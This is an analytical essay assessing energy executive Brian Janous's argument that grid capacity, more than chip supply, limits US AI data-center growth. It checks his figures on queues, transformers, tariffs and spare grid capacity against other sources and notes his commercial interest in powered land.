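# Brian Janous's argument that grid power limits the growth of AI data centers

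## Who Brian Janous is and what he claims

Brian Janous is an American energy executive who ran energy strategy at Microsoft from 2011 to 2023 and then co-founded Cloverleaf Infrastructure, a company that prepares sites with electricity for data centers. He argues that electric power, more than the supply of chips, will limit how fast companies can add computing capacity for AI. He says power plants and transmission lines take years to build, while AI companies' demand changes in months. He adds that utilities have little reason to hurry, because data centers pay far less for electricity than it is worth to them, a gap he calls the watt-bit spread.

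If Janous is right, the pace of AI growth in the United States depends at least as much on permits and electrical transformers as on chip factories. He also makes his living selling access to grid power, which he says is scarce.

### From paying bills to selling sites

Janous studied finance and philosophy and spent twelve years in the energy industry before joining Microsoft, according to the biography accompanying Hidden Forces' podcast interview *How to Remake the Electric Grid for AI*. As a consultant, he had advised large companies on how to buy power. Microsoft hired him in 2011 as its first energy employee. In late 2024 he told Shayle Kann, an investor who hosts Latitude Media's podcast *Catalyst*, that at first he could not see why the job existed. His group was a cost center, "just paying utility bills", and a former manager guessed that Steve Ballmer, then the chief executive, thought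 about energy for one minute a year.

Microsoft was then adding tens of megawatts of data-center demand, which grew to hundreds over the decade. Janous eventually led a team of more than 100 people, oversaw contracts for more than 15 gigawatts of renewable power, and helped plan the siting of more than 4 gigawatts of data centers. He left in August 2023. In 2024, he told Fierce Network for its article *Move over fiber, power is the biggest data center challenge* that by the time he left, his group had concluded that energy was all that mattered in choosing a site.

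Janous founded Cloverleaf in February 2024 with David Berry, who had co-founded two developers of clean energy and transmission, and Jonathan Abebe, who came from the US Department of Energy. The company buys land, spends up to a year working out with the local utility how to power it, obtains the permits, and sells the site to someone who wants to build on it. The industry calls such sites powered land. In 2024, Janous told DCD, a data-center trade magazine, that Cloverleaf had "zero interest" in building data centers itself. It was looking for sites of 500 megawatts to a gigawatt or more. A gigawatt is roughly the peak demand of the city of Seattle.

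### Capacity, peaks and queues

Janous's claim is about capacity, which is easy to confuse with energy. Capacity is the most power that a plant, line or site can supply or draw at one moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Energy is power used over time, measured in megawatt-hours. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour, or 876,000 a year. Its owner could contract with wind farms for all of that energy and still be unable to get 100 MW to the site on a windless August evening.

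On Latitude Media's podcast *Open Circuit* in March 2026, Janous recalled that during the 2010s he and his peers at the large cloud companies bought as many megawatt-hours of renewable power as they could get. He said they hardly thought about capacity, because utilities had overbuilt in the 2000s and had plenty to spare. Connecting a 50 or 100 MW data center was fairly simple.

A utility must build its grid to meet peak demand, the highest draw of the year, which lasts only a handful of hours. Much of the equipment sits idle for much of the rest of the year. A new data center is therefore hard to accommodate mainly because of what it adds at the peak. A flexible load, one that can cut its draw from the grid during those few hours, is much easier to serve. Janous relies heavily on this point. In a later interview on Latitude Media's *Catalyst*, he discussed whether a data center that runs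 around the clock needs new supply around the clock, given that utilities plan for peaks.

People in the industry, including Janous, use the word "queue" for two different waiting lists. The generator queue holds proposed power plants awaiting permission to connect to the grid, so a long one is a sign that supply is being held up. The other list holds large-load requests, which come from big consumers, such as data centers, that want a utility to supply them. A long list of these requests is a sign of demand, though much of that demand may be imaginary. Janous told Kann that a developer could get a place in line for only $10,000. He thought that about 15 GW was real out of the 80 to 90 GW of requests that the utility AEP had reportedly received by mid-2024.

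Finally, a binding constraint is the input in shortest supply, such that more of it would raise output while more of the others would not. If a company owns chips that would draw 150 MW but has a site with only 100 MW, it can run 100 MW of them. In general, it can run min(C, P), the smaller of the power its chips could use (C) and the power it can get (P). Here power binds, because another thousand chips would add nothing, while another 10 MW of supply would add 10 MW of computing. If the chips would draw 100 MW and the site had 150 MW, chips would bind instead. An input can be scarce and expensive without binding, and the binding input can differ by year and by site.

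### What he has said, and when

Janous says he concluded around 2020, before the AI boom, that if cloud computing merely kept growing at the rate of the previous decade, its yearly additions would be too large for the grid by the middle of the 2020s. He recalled on *Open Circuit* that in early 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, colleagues at Microsoft were debating whether they would run out of chips or power first, and that he was sure it would be power.

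Janous told this story three years later, when it made him look good, but it has some support from Caroline Golin, who then led energy market development at Google. She said on the same podcast that she had been in the same argument at Google, where computing demand was planned on a cycle of two years at best and power on a cycle of thirty. Golin was in a position to know, but she is not a neutral source, because she is a friend of Janous and now works for the power company NRG.

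The statements he made nearer the time deserve more weight. On a podcast in 2023, after he left Microsoft, he discussed how to build markets around the grid. By early 2024 he was making the argument about speed explicitly. In *New demand is straining the grid. Here's how to tackle it*, he said his realization came in the spring of 2023, when AI had made a huge leap in about six months but the infrastructure to power it took years.

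Janous told DCD that the six months separated GPT-3 from GPT-3.5, but in another interview he said they separated GPT-3.5 from GPT-4. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, came out less than four months before GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. The error doesn't weaken his argument, since a shorter interval makes the contrast with years of construction sharper, but it does suggest that readers should check his dates.

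The fullest early version of his argument appeared on June 25, 2024, when Goldman Sachs interviewed him in Nathan and Grimberg's *Gen AI* (2024), an issue of its research series on whether spending on AI would pay off. Janous said that the debate over chips and power was settled and that everyone now agreed that "over the medium-to-longer term the major constraint will be power". In the same issue, Goldman's own semiconductor analysts argued that chips would constrain AI over the next few years, because of shortages in high-bandwidth memory and in the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. Both views can be true if chips are the main constraint first and power later. They are harder to reconcile with the *Open Circuit* anecdote, in which power runs out first. The 2024 wording is more careful, so his argument should be judged by it.

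In October 2024, Janous published a LinkedIn post about the watt-bit spread. When Kann asked him in an interview late that year whether the spread might be a passing effect of the boom, he said that demand for computing would exceed the available power until about 2030, and that he expected the market to return to some kind of equilibrium after that. Latitude Media quoted the forecast in an article on the interview. The podcast reissued the conversation in August 2025 as Catalyst with Shayle Kann's *Explaining the ‘Watt-Bit Spread’* (2025), with an editor's note that called the uncertainties of data-center construction as pressing as ever. The watt-bit spread was again the theme a month later, when he appeared on Watt It Takes' *Cloverleaf Infrastructure Co-Founder and CCO Brian Janous* (2025).

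In March 2026 he said that chief executives of technology companies still called him asking for a site with power in twelve months. He answered that "no one has power 12 months from now".

When Janous returned to Latitude Media's *Catalyst* in September 2026, the conversation was mostly about local opposition to data centers. Communities that had welcomed them a few years earlier were now fighting them, and Janous conceded that a developer could have the facts on its side and still lose. He had already told DCD in 2024 that more moratoriums were inevitable. Still, this opposition complicates his claim that power limits growth, because if it stops a project that has a power supply lined up, power was not that project's binding constraint.

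### How far the claim reaches

Janous's claim in these statements is mostly about the United States, so it is narrower than "AI will run out of power". He mentions Dublin and Amsterdam, whose authorities have restricted data centers, as a warning of what American states might do. He says little about countries that build grids quickly.

Janous is also making a claim about the speed of growth, not a permanent ceiling. He told Goldman that he was on balance optimistic that the country would manage, though the next decade would probably be painful. He said this in mid-2024, so the decade would end in about 2034, but a few months later he was saying 2030. He has not explained the difference, though there may be little to explain, since both were rough guesses made in conversation. The 2030 date is the better one to test him against because it is more definite.

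Janous describes a shortage of capacity that can be delivered at a given place by a given date, not a shortage of energy in the country as a whole. On *Open Circuit* he accepted an estimate by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that better use of the existing grid could free about 100 GW, and he said that capacity is available to those who know where to look. But he argues that a data center needs its power at a particular substation, for example a gigawatt in 2027, and that getting the spare capacity takes agreements among a utility, its regulators and owners of batteries or other equipment, which few developers know how to arrange. In 2024 he expected demand to be extremely local, with Northern Virginia perhaps needing to double its grid capacity in ten years.

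Stated this way, the claim would be doubtful if American companies generally had powered data centers standing half empty for lack of chips, or if utilities began to connect gigawatt sites as fast as customers asked for them.

### What Janous stands to gain

Cloverleaf announced in July 2024 that it had raised about $300 million, with backing from the investment firms NGP Energy Capital Management and Sandbrook Capital. Commercial Observer's *Rise of the Data Center 'Wildcatters'* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the company has since sold a 1,900-acre Wisconsin site with 1.3 GW of power to the developer Vantage Data Centers for $200 million, or about $105,000 an acre. Vantage was paying for access to electricity, and Cloverleaf can charge more for such sites the scarcer they are, or the scarcer buyers believe them to be.

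In February 2026, Axios' *Power broker in AI boom draws takeover interest* cited an unnamed source who said that several potential buyers were courting Cloverleaf and that a decision could come within weeks. The company then had about 30 employees and was pursuing projects of 10 to 15 GW, according to the article. No takeover appears to have followed, but on August 21, 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, bought a minority stake. Cloverleaf's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, confirmed the deal in *Kirkland Advises Cloverleaf Infrastructure on Strategic Partnership with NVIDIA* (2026). Neither company disclosed the terms, but Dina (2026), in *Nvidia buys into a third land and power company this month*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that put the expected investment at several hundred million dollars. Janous, a co-founder, was still chief commercial officer in September.

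Under the commercial part of the partnership, Cloverleaf will plan its sites with DSX, Nvidia's platform for designing and running AI data centers, and its customers will be able to deal with Nvidia for chips, networking and software, according to StorageNewsletter's *Cloverleaf Infrastructure Forms Strategic Partnership with Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia is the chief seller of chips, and its spending on land and power is some evidence that it worries about where those chips will go. But the deal doesn't prove Janous's case. Vaughan's *Nvidia is Using Land and Electricity Deals to Lock In Its Hardware* describes a race to secure data-center capacity before rivals do, and a company could want that even if power were only moderately scarce.

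Janous benefits if power is scarce in general but obtainable with the right help, because Cloverleaf's pitch is that it can unlock unused grid capacity. In early 2024 he was also advising LineVision, which sells technology for getting more out of existing power lines, one of the remedies he recommends. Fierce Network reported that his answer to the shortage was to work with utilities, adding "perhaps unsurprisingly, coming from Cloverleaf". Local opposition to data centers may also help a company that already holds approved sites. In August 2026, Axios ran his picture beside the headline *Data center backlash boosting powered-land values*.

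Janous's financial interest in selling powered land doesn't refute his argument. He and Golin both say he held this view at Microsoft, before he had any sites to sell, and someone who expects a power shortage may reasonably go into the business of supplying power. But his interest is a good reason to check his evidence, where possible against people who have no powered land to sell.

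## Why new power takes longer to add than new chips

Janous argues that technology companies often want electricity sooner than utilities can deliver it. The companies ask for hundreds of megawatts, or a gigawatt, within one to three years. A utility that must build lines and power plants to serve them often needs five years or more. He made the argument in most detail in 2024, and other sources confirm most of his figures and correct a few.

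### From tens of megawatts to gigawatts

When Janous joined Microsoft, its data centers drew only a couple of hundred megawatts, so the yearly additions were small. On Latitude Media's *Catalyst* in mid-2024, he explained that growth at a steady percentage requires ever larger additions. At 30% a year, for example, a company with 200 MW adds 60 MW, while a company with 3 GW adds 900 MW. By about 2020, his team was looking for hundreds of megawatts a year, if not gigawatts.

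AI then made individual sites larger. Cloud companies group their data centers into "regions", clusters close enough together to look like one machine to the customer, and in the late 2010s a big region drew a few hundred megawatts. In the summer of 2022, colleagues began asking Janous odd questions about how large a data center could be. They were asking because of training, the process of building an AI model from data. Janous said that the architecture of these models was not his field, but as he understood it, training tolerates so little delay that the whole system has to sit in one building, on one campus or very close together. A company that wanted a gigawatt for training therefore could not use ten 100 MW connections around the country. This part of the argument weakens if companies learn to split training between distant sites.

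Few points on the grid can supply a gigawatt. Many of them are on lines owned by American Electric Power (AEP), a utility that serves parts of 11 states and has the country's largest network of 765-kilovolt lines. The power a line carries is its voltage times its current, and the heat it loses grows with the square of the current, so a higher-voltage line can carry more power and lose less of it as heat. According to AEP, one 765-kilovolt circuit carries up to six times as much power as a 345-kilovolt circuit, with half the losses.

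Janous told DCD in 2024 that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft had all bought land in Ohio and Indiana to get access to those lines. Utility Dive reported that spring that Amazon planned to spend $11 billion on data centers in AEP's Indiana territory and that Google had broken ground on a $2 billion complex there. A writer for The Information who toured New Albany, Ohio, in 2024 found that AEP was selling out of high-voltage capacity. In a later filing with PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, AEP listed 6.7 GW of planned demand in Ohio from customers who controlled land but were waiting for transmission capacity. This is good evidence for Janous's argument, although these customers had not yet signed agreements and some may never build. It also fits Gillett's argument in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (2026) that the United States has enough electricity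 for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them.

### How much of AEP's demand was real

AEP was also Janous's main example of how much demand utilities faced. He told Nathan and Grimberg in an interview that the company had 80 to 90 GW of requests, but that figure was too low. A month earlier, AEP's interim chief executive, Ben Fowke, had told a Senate committee that it had 108 GW (*Statement of Ben Fowke*, 2024).

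The 15 GW that Janous thought was real was AEP's own number, so his estimate doesn't independently confirm it. Fowke had told investors in April that customers wanted up to 15 GW by 2030, with "many, many" more gigawatts possible from other inquiries. Janous treated the 15 GW as roughly all the real demand, while AEP had described it as the firmer part of a longer list. He was probably too cautious, since by early 2026 AEP expected 56 GW of new demand by 2030, according to New Project Media's *AEP doubles data center pipeline to 56 GW, discusses four active RFPs*.

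Janous called 15 GW massive because AEP owned only about 23 GW of power plants. Fowke's testimony confirms the 23 GW, but AEP also delivers power that other companies generate, so its peak demand is a better basis for comparison. Data Center Frontier's *Amid Rising Power Prices, AEP Expects 15 GW* gives that as 35 GW at the end of 2023. The new customers would add 43% to that, rather than the 65% that Janous's comparison implies. That is still a lot to add in about six years to a system that, Fowke said, had taken more than a century to build.

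### Why utilities need years

American utilities had little recent practice at expanding. Janous said they had seen no growth in demand for almost two decades, and Fowke told the Senate much the same. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Rob Gramlich, president of the consultancy Grid Strategies, said that the expansions of the 1980s and 1990s had left utilities with spare capacity, and that the industry "got out of practice" over 25 years.

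To add capacity, a utility must first get permits and its regulators' approval. It must then order equipment from the same few manufacturers that other utilities use before it can finish building. Fowke said that new customers typically expected power in one to three years, but that connecting a very large one and building the generation to serve it could sometimes take five to ten. Companies were also building fewer high-voltage transmission lines. The country added an average of 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s but only 645 a year in the second half of the decade. Fowke was asking Congress for faster permitting and for help with pollution rules, so he had some reason to stress delay. But he also wanted to attract these customers, and telling them that they might wait ten years was unlikely to help.

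Janous usually contrasts the years it takes to add power with the months between one AI model and the next. That contrast doesn't quite apply to chips, because a new chip factory also takes years to build. But a chip maker can ship chips anywhere in the world, while a utility has to bring new capacity to a particular site.

### The wait for power plants

In 2024 Janous said that the capacity of power projects waiting to connect to the grid had grown by nearly 30% in a year, and that waits ran from 40 to 70 months. Both figures are for power plants, not data centers.

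Data from Berkeley Lab support both figures. *Grid connection backlog grows by 30% in 2023* (2024) put the queue at nearly 2,600 GW, about twice the capacity of all existing American power plants. The lab's fuller study, *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2024), found that a typical plant finished in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its connection request to commercial operation, up from less than two years in 2008. In most regions the grid operator spends more than three years studying what upgrades a plant will require and who should pay for them. The developer then signs a connection agreement and builds the plant, which took about two more years for plants finished between 2016 and 2023.

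The length of the wait is stronger evidence for Janous's argument than the growth of the queue, which can reflect more hopeful applicants as well as slower processing. More than 95% of the waiting capacity was solar, wind and storage, which new tax credits had made more attractive. Developers had built only 14% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2018.

The queue has since become shorter, but the wait has hardly changed. The American Public Power Association, summarizing the lab's July 2026 edition, reports that the queue had fallen to 2,061 GW but plants still took more than five years to reach operation. Advanced Energy United (2026) gives a median of 60 months for 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives the most hopeful figures, with a median of 4.8 years for plants that began operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years in 2025. The 2026 figure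 covers a short period, and the median depends on which plants happen to finish in that time.

All of these national figures fall within or close to Janous's range, but PJM is much slower. The average there was over eight years in 2025, according to an analysis by the research organization RMI cited in Quartz (2026). Janous's range was therefore too short for PJM, which covers Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market.

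### The wait for data centers

A data center may connect quickly where the grid has room, or wait years for a substation in a region with plenty of power plants. The generator queue affects it only indirectly. A utility that connects 10 GW of round-the-clock demand needs 10 GW of new capacity plus a reserve, and that capacity has to go through the queue. Gramlich told Osmonbekov that utilities generally don't connect customers they cannot serve reliably. He therefore expects the shortage to cause years of waiting, or connections that the utility may interrupt when the grid is strained, more than blackouts.

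Figures for this wait are scarcer and less consistent. PNNL, a US national laboratory, notes that utilities have no standard way of managing large-load requests. The episode summary for Paces' *Orchestrating Power for Data Centers with Brian Janous of Cloverleaf* describes utilities as overwhelmed by speculative "two chucks in a truck" proposals. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, gives an average wait of seven years for a 100 MW connection in Northern Virginia, while the consultancy KPMG reports delays of up to four years for large-load projects in general. The two figures may not conflict, since a delay beyond the planned date is shorter than the whole wait.

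Electrical Contractor also reports that Northern Virginia added more than 1 GW of data-center capacity in 2025 despite the long wait for power, which is possible if enough customers applied years before. The wait matters most to a company that decides today that it needs more power. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, who has no powered land to sell, told Osmonbekov that she expected 50 to 60% of data-center projects to take longer than the one to two years their owners hoped for. Besides power, Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, names local opposition and shortages of skilled labor as causes of delay.

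### Transformers and turbines

A project with every permit still needs transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and the equipment they connect, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that control and isolate circuits. Janous said in 2024 that the wait for both had grown substantially. He was right about transformers, whose average lead time rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* reports lead times in the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, both slightly shorter than in the previous quarter. Switchgear took 44 weeks.

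A reasonable reading of the 2026 figures is that a large transformer takes two to four years to arrive. pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lead times of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. The figures differ because PwC was describing the worst cases and Rystad a minimum.

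Gas turbines may take even longer to get, which matters because gas plants are the usual way to add generation that runs on demand. Enki AI's *Grid Component Shortages* gives a lead time of three to seven years, crediting S&P Global. The figure is second-hand and the range is wide, so it is only a rough guide.

### What 2% a year adds up to

Janous also used a calculation to argue that even modest growth would be hard to meet. The American grid handles about 800 GW at its peak. If that grows by 2% a year, he said, utilities will have to add "well in excess of 100 GW". He didn't say by when. Compounded at 2% a year, 800 GW grows by 83 GW in five years, 101 GW in six and 175 GW in ten. His interviewer had begun by asking about forecasts for the next five years, but his figure is too high for that period. It fits a ten-year period, even before counting the reserve that utilities keep above the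 peak.

AI would account for only part of this growth. Goldman's utilities analysts estimated in the same issue that data centers would need 47 GW of new generation by 2030. Gramlich attributes about half of current growth to data centers and the rest to electric vehicles, heating and factories, all of which compete for the same equipment. The 2% figure now looks low, because NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, projected in 2025 that the continent's summer peak would rise by more than 224 GW in ten years.

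### Could efficiency make the problem go away?

Cloud computing did not consume the world's electricity in the 2010s, though many people had expected it to. Grimberg asked Janous why AI should be different. He answered that the decade had given "a false sense of comfort", because most of the electricity savings came from companies closing their own inefficient server rooms and moving to the cloud, which they could do only once.

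As evidence, he cited power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a data center draws divided by the power that reaches its servers. Companies' own server rooms had a PUE of 2 to 3, compared with about 1.3 for the cloud. Today's average, he said, is around 1.1. A site with a PUE of 1.1 that draws 100 MW already delivers about 91 MW to its servers, so lowering its PUE to 1, the minimum, would save only about 9%.

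That arithmetic is correct, but PUE measures the efficiency of buildings, not how much computing a server does with each watt. Janous's own figures suggest that better buildings accounted for only part of the efficiency gains in the 2010s. Cutting PUE from 2 or 3 to 1.3 lets a company run 1.5 to 2.3 times as much server power on the same supply. If computing grew by more than that while electricity use stayed nearly flat, more efficient or busier servers must have made up the difference. Filling idle servers is also a gain that companies can make only once, but chip makers can keep improving chips. Kash Rangan, a Goldman software analyst, said in the same issue that the human brain is 10,000 times as effective as generative AI per unit of power. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that chips have far more room to improve than buildings do.

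Janous argued on *Catalyst* that more efficient chips would not reduce the demand for power. If Meta found a site where it could draw 3 GW, and Nvidia released a chip twice as efficient the next day, he said, Meta would still build a 3 GW data center rather than a 1.5 GW one. It would get twice the computing, which it would want because companies are competing to build the most powerful models. He connected this with the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. In the Meta example, however, power consumption stays at 3 GW. It would rise only if cheaper computing made Meta want more than twice as much computing.

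The example gives good reason to doubt that better chips will reduce demand for power while the race lasts. But it also shows Meta doubling its computing without more power from the grid. Even if power limits AI, computing can still grow as fast as chips improve, and faster if new power arrives. Janous's reply therefore supports a limit on how many gigawatts companies can add more than a limit on how much computing they can do.

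### Could the technology companies buy their way out?

Grimberg also asked why companies with nearly endless capital could not simply pay for the power they needed. "If this was simply an issue of money, it would have already been solved," Janous replied. Technology companies go through the same regulatory processes as utilities and order from the same suppliers. He cited Amazon's purchase of a data center beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The purchase secured power for Amazon but added nothing to the country's supply, because the plant was already four decades old.

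Money can still help one company get ahead of another. Power developers and data-center operators are competing for limited factory slots, according to pv magazine, but moving one buyer up the line pushes another back. The total supply stays the same until manufacturers expand, which they are now doing. Rystad expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026 (a gigavolt-ampere is roughly a gigawatt), with the United States in the lead. Janous was right that money could not solve the problem quickly, but judging by these new factories, it can shorten the wait over several years. Some companies are also paying for power plants at their own sites, although in 2024 Janous insisted that expanding the grid was the only way to increase supply within the decade.

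## Why high demand does not bring power sooner, and what Janous would change

In most markets, a shortage pushes up prices, which draws in more supply. Janous argues that this barely works for data-center electricity. AI companies would pay a large premium to get power sooner, but utilities charge regulated rates that are the same whenever the power arrives. He wants utilities to charge more for earlier power and spend the money on getting more out of the existing grid.

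### The watt-bit spread

Janous modeled the watt-bit spread on the spark spread, a measure of whether a gas plant is worth running. The spark spread is the value of a megawatt-hour of electricity minus the cost of the gas a plant burns to make it. For example, if a plant burns 7 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas per megawatt-hour, gas costs $3 per million BTU, and the electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, the spread is $40 − $21 = $19.

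A data center turns electricity into computing, so the watt-bit spread is the value of the computing minus the cost of the electricity. In late 2024, Janous told Kann on Latitude Media's *Catalyst* that he didn't know of any energy conversion with a greater return. He gave no figure for the spread, which depends on how much money AI will eventually make.

He argued that a company could easily accept a utility doubling its price for infrastructure if that let the company start using its chips a year or two earlier. A data center, including its chips, cost about $25 million per megawatt, or $25 billion per gigawatt. If a utility asked for $1 billion of infrastructure to supply that gigawatt, the sum would sound enormous, but the company would spend another $24 billion on the project. Doubling the utility's price would raise the total to $26 billion, an increase of 4%.

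The $1 billion looks too low to include a new power plant. Janous later put the cost of gas generation at a data center at roughly $2,700 per kilowatt, or $2.7 billion per gigawatt. That would raise the original $25 billion by 11%, which is still modest. But these numbers show only that companies can afford to pay more for power, not that the computing will be worth its cost. Janous conceded to Kann that the boom might have inflated the spread, though he expected the power shortage to support it until about 2030.

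### Why utilities do not hurry

A regulated utility earns a return on what it invests, but it sells power at the same price in 2027 as in 2030, so it earns no premium for delivering sooner. To explain the utility's position, Janous compared two ways of running a factory. In lean manufacturing, a company holds as little stock as possible and lets customers wait when parts run short. Under the "theory of constraints", it finds the step that tends to hold up the others and keeps spare capacity there. AI companies favor the theory of constraints, because one missing transformer can leave billions of dollars of chips idle. A utility that stockpiled transformers would bear the cost while its customers got most of the benefit.

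Janous exaggerated when he said that utilities had no incentive to go faster. A utility that connects a data center three years sooner collects three more years of revenue from it, and Janous himself said that utilities compete to attract such customers. But the utility gains little compared with what the customer loses from the delay. Kann added that utilities must satisfy their regulators and put reliability first, so they could not simply raise prices and build.

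Utilities also tend to earn more from construction than from using existing equipment well. Hledik, Lam and Peters (2026), in *The Untapped Grid*, a Brattle Group report, modeled a utility whose peak demand grows by a third. Its annual earnings rise from $317 million to $435 million if it meets the growth by building, but only to $390 million if it makes better use of its system and builds less. That gap remains even though the model lets shareholders keep a tenth of some of the savings. The utility would therefore earn more from the plan that connects customers later.

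### Paying more for earlier power

Janous proposes an "advanced grid tariff", a name he credits to journalist Katie Fehrenbacher. A customer that wanted power in 2027 instead of 2030 would pay a higher demand charge, the part of an electricity bill that depends on the customer's highest draw. The utility would spend the money on equipment it could install quickly, including new technologies whose cost it could not justify charging to all its customers. He compared this to the green tariff under which Google pays for geothermal power in Nevada. Latitude Media reported in late 2024 that no advanced grid tariff yet existed.

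Kann's main concern was that a utility might collect the premium for only two or three years if the shortage ended around 2030, while power plants and transmission lines last 20 to 40 years. Janous replied that customers would pay extra only for early delivery and normal rates after that, and that the equipment would stay in use because data centers rarely shut down. This works only if the data center gets built, and Janous also said that AI companies were reluctant to sign billion-dollar commitments to utilities, because even a company sure that AI would grow could not predict its own share of the market.

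There is also a limit to what customers will pay. In March 2026, Janous said on Latitude Media's *Open Circuit* that companies cared little about price when they needed power for a couple of years, but that few would sign up for 30 years at $150 per megawatt-hour. The arithmetic supports him. A data center drawing a steady gigawatt uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, so paying $150 rather than, say, $50 for each one adds $876 million a year. The extra cost is about $1.8 billion over two years, or 7% of the cost of a $25 billion data center, but over 30 years it reaches $26 billion, which is more than the data center itself costs.

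Kann and Janous agreed that the tariff must not raise other customers' bills. Janous said that utilities had divided costs among classes of customers for decades, and that data centers could lower everyone's rates because they help pay for the grid at all hours. Whether they do depends on how much they pay. In the Brattle model, new equipment costs 30% more than the existing system on average, but new customers pay rates based on the old costs. If the utility builds new equipment to serve them, everyone's rates rise by 1.4%.

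Some utilities have since dealt with the risk that customers won't show up. Harvard's Salata Institute reports that AEP's projected data-center demand in Ohio fell from roughly 30 GW to around 13 GW after regulators approved a tariff requiring firm contracts. In Virginia, according to the Belfer Center, a new tariff makes large customers pay 85% of transmission capacity costs while still ramping up. Such rules protect other customers and discourage speculators, but they don't financially reward utilities for delivering power sooner. Janous regarded such guarantees as the basics and said in 2024 that utilities had yet to do the more inventive work.

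### Getting more from the existing grid

Janous's technical remedies follow from the fact that utilities plan for peak demand. He argues that a data center running around the clock doesn't need a new power plant that also runs around the clock, as long as the utility can still meet demand on the hottest summer day and the coldest winter morning.

Janous describes the grid as moving power through space and time. Transmission lines carry it from places with a surplus, and batteries store it for hours when it is scarce. Grid-enhancing technologies can let existing lines carry more. For example, how much power a line can safely carry depends on how hot it gets, so a utility that measures the weather can send more through it on a cool or windy day. Hledik and colleagues report that the utility PPL increased capacity by 15 to 17% this way.

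Flexible load is another way to reduce the peak. In mid-2024, on Latitude Media's *Under the hood of data center power demand*, Janous described an arrangement in Dublin. Data centers were using almost 20% of Ireland's electricity, and the grid operator was moving toward a moratorium on new ones. Janous said that Microsoft and others persuaded the operator to offer connections to dispatchable data centers, meaning ones that could run their own generators when the grid was short of power. By his account, every new data center in Dublin was by then getting a gas generator.

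Under this arrangement, a 100 MW data center can draw 100 MW from the grid for most of the year. When demand on the grid nears its peak, the data center starts its generator and draws little or nothing, so the grid operator needs hardly any extra capacity to serve it. But the customer has to buy a generator that may seldom run and that burns gas when it does. Janous was on Microsoft's side of the negotiation, so his account may overstate the company's part in it.

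In Wisconsin, the extra capacity came from the supply side. Cloverleaf's 1.3 GW site in Port Washington is now part of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate data-center program. Janous said on *Open Circuit* that 1,500 MW of wind, solar and storage made up only part of the site's supply plan. Planners count only the power each source can be relied on to deliver at the peak. Janous didn't give the percentages they used, but as an illustration, if the 1,500 MW were split equally among the three and planners counted 15% of the wind, 30% of the solar and 90% of the storage, it would provide 675 MW, about half of what the site needs.

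Often a site lacks only part of the power it needs. Golin recalled that Google once could not connect a project of several gigawatts because the utility was 200 MW short. After much discussion, the utility found that investments in its local distribution system could free up about 200 MW. In principle, a developer could cover such a shortfall with a virtual power plant, a large group of home batteries, thermostats and other devices that an operator controls together. In 2025 Janous said that Cloverleaf was close to doing this on a couple of projects, but nobody had yet done it at any real scale.

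### How much room the grid has

The best-known estimate comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025). They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that together serve 95% of the country's peak load. They assumed that each area's grid could again serve its highest summer and winter demand from those years, then added a constant new load to every hour. If D is existing demand, L the new load and T the seasonal peak, the new load must cut its draw by max(0, D + L − T). With a peak of 100 GW, existing demand of 95 GW and a new load of 10 GW, the cut is 5 GW.

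The team increased L until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy the new load would use in a year. The grid had room for 76 GW of new load at a limit of 0.25%, 98 GW at 0.5%, and 126 GW at 1%. The 0.25% limit is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year, but most of the cuts were partial, so they were spread over 85 hours. They lasted 1.7 hours on average.

Whether AI companies would accept such cuts is less clear. Long and Lee (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, a Goldman Sachs Global Institute article, argue that they should, since a company can pause a model's training, save its progress and resume later. But one AI operator told Janous that it would rather shut down for a planned week than for a few hours every afternoon. A data center can also draw less power from the grid while it keeps computing. Norris and colleagues count running on-site generators as a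 cut, and a large battery could cover an interruption of an hour or two.

More seriously, the study leaves out the limits of transmission lines. Norris and colleagues say their results are not an accurate estimate of how much load the grid could add. The results may be too low in one respect, because utilities keep reserves above the highest demand they have seen. But the 76 GW is spare generating capacity across whole regions, and transmission lines may be unable to deliver some of it to a particular data center.

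In the Brattle report, Hledik and colleagues modeled an imaginary utility with a peak of 3,000 MW that must serve 1,000 MW of new demand, half of it from large customers such as data centers. In the efficient case, half of the large customers' demand needs no new infrastructure, because they use less power at the peak or generate their own. The utility also pays for 500 MW of batteries, flexible demand and other small resources. Average use of its generating capacity rises from 43% to 53%, and rates fall by 3.4%. New customers wait one to five years instead of five to ten.

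Brattle calls its model of one imaginary utility a proof of concept, and the coalition that commissioned it promotes better use of the grid. On *Open Circuit*, Janous accepted 100 GW of spare capacity as Brattle's estimate. Norris's 98 GW estimate is therefore better support for that figure than Brattle's model.

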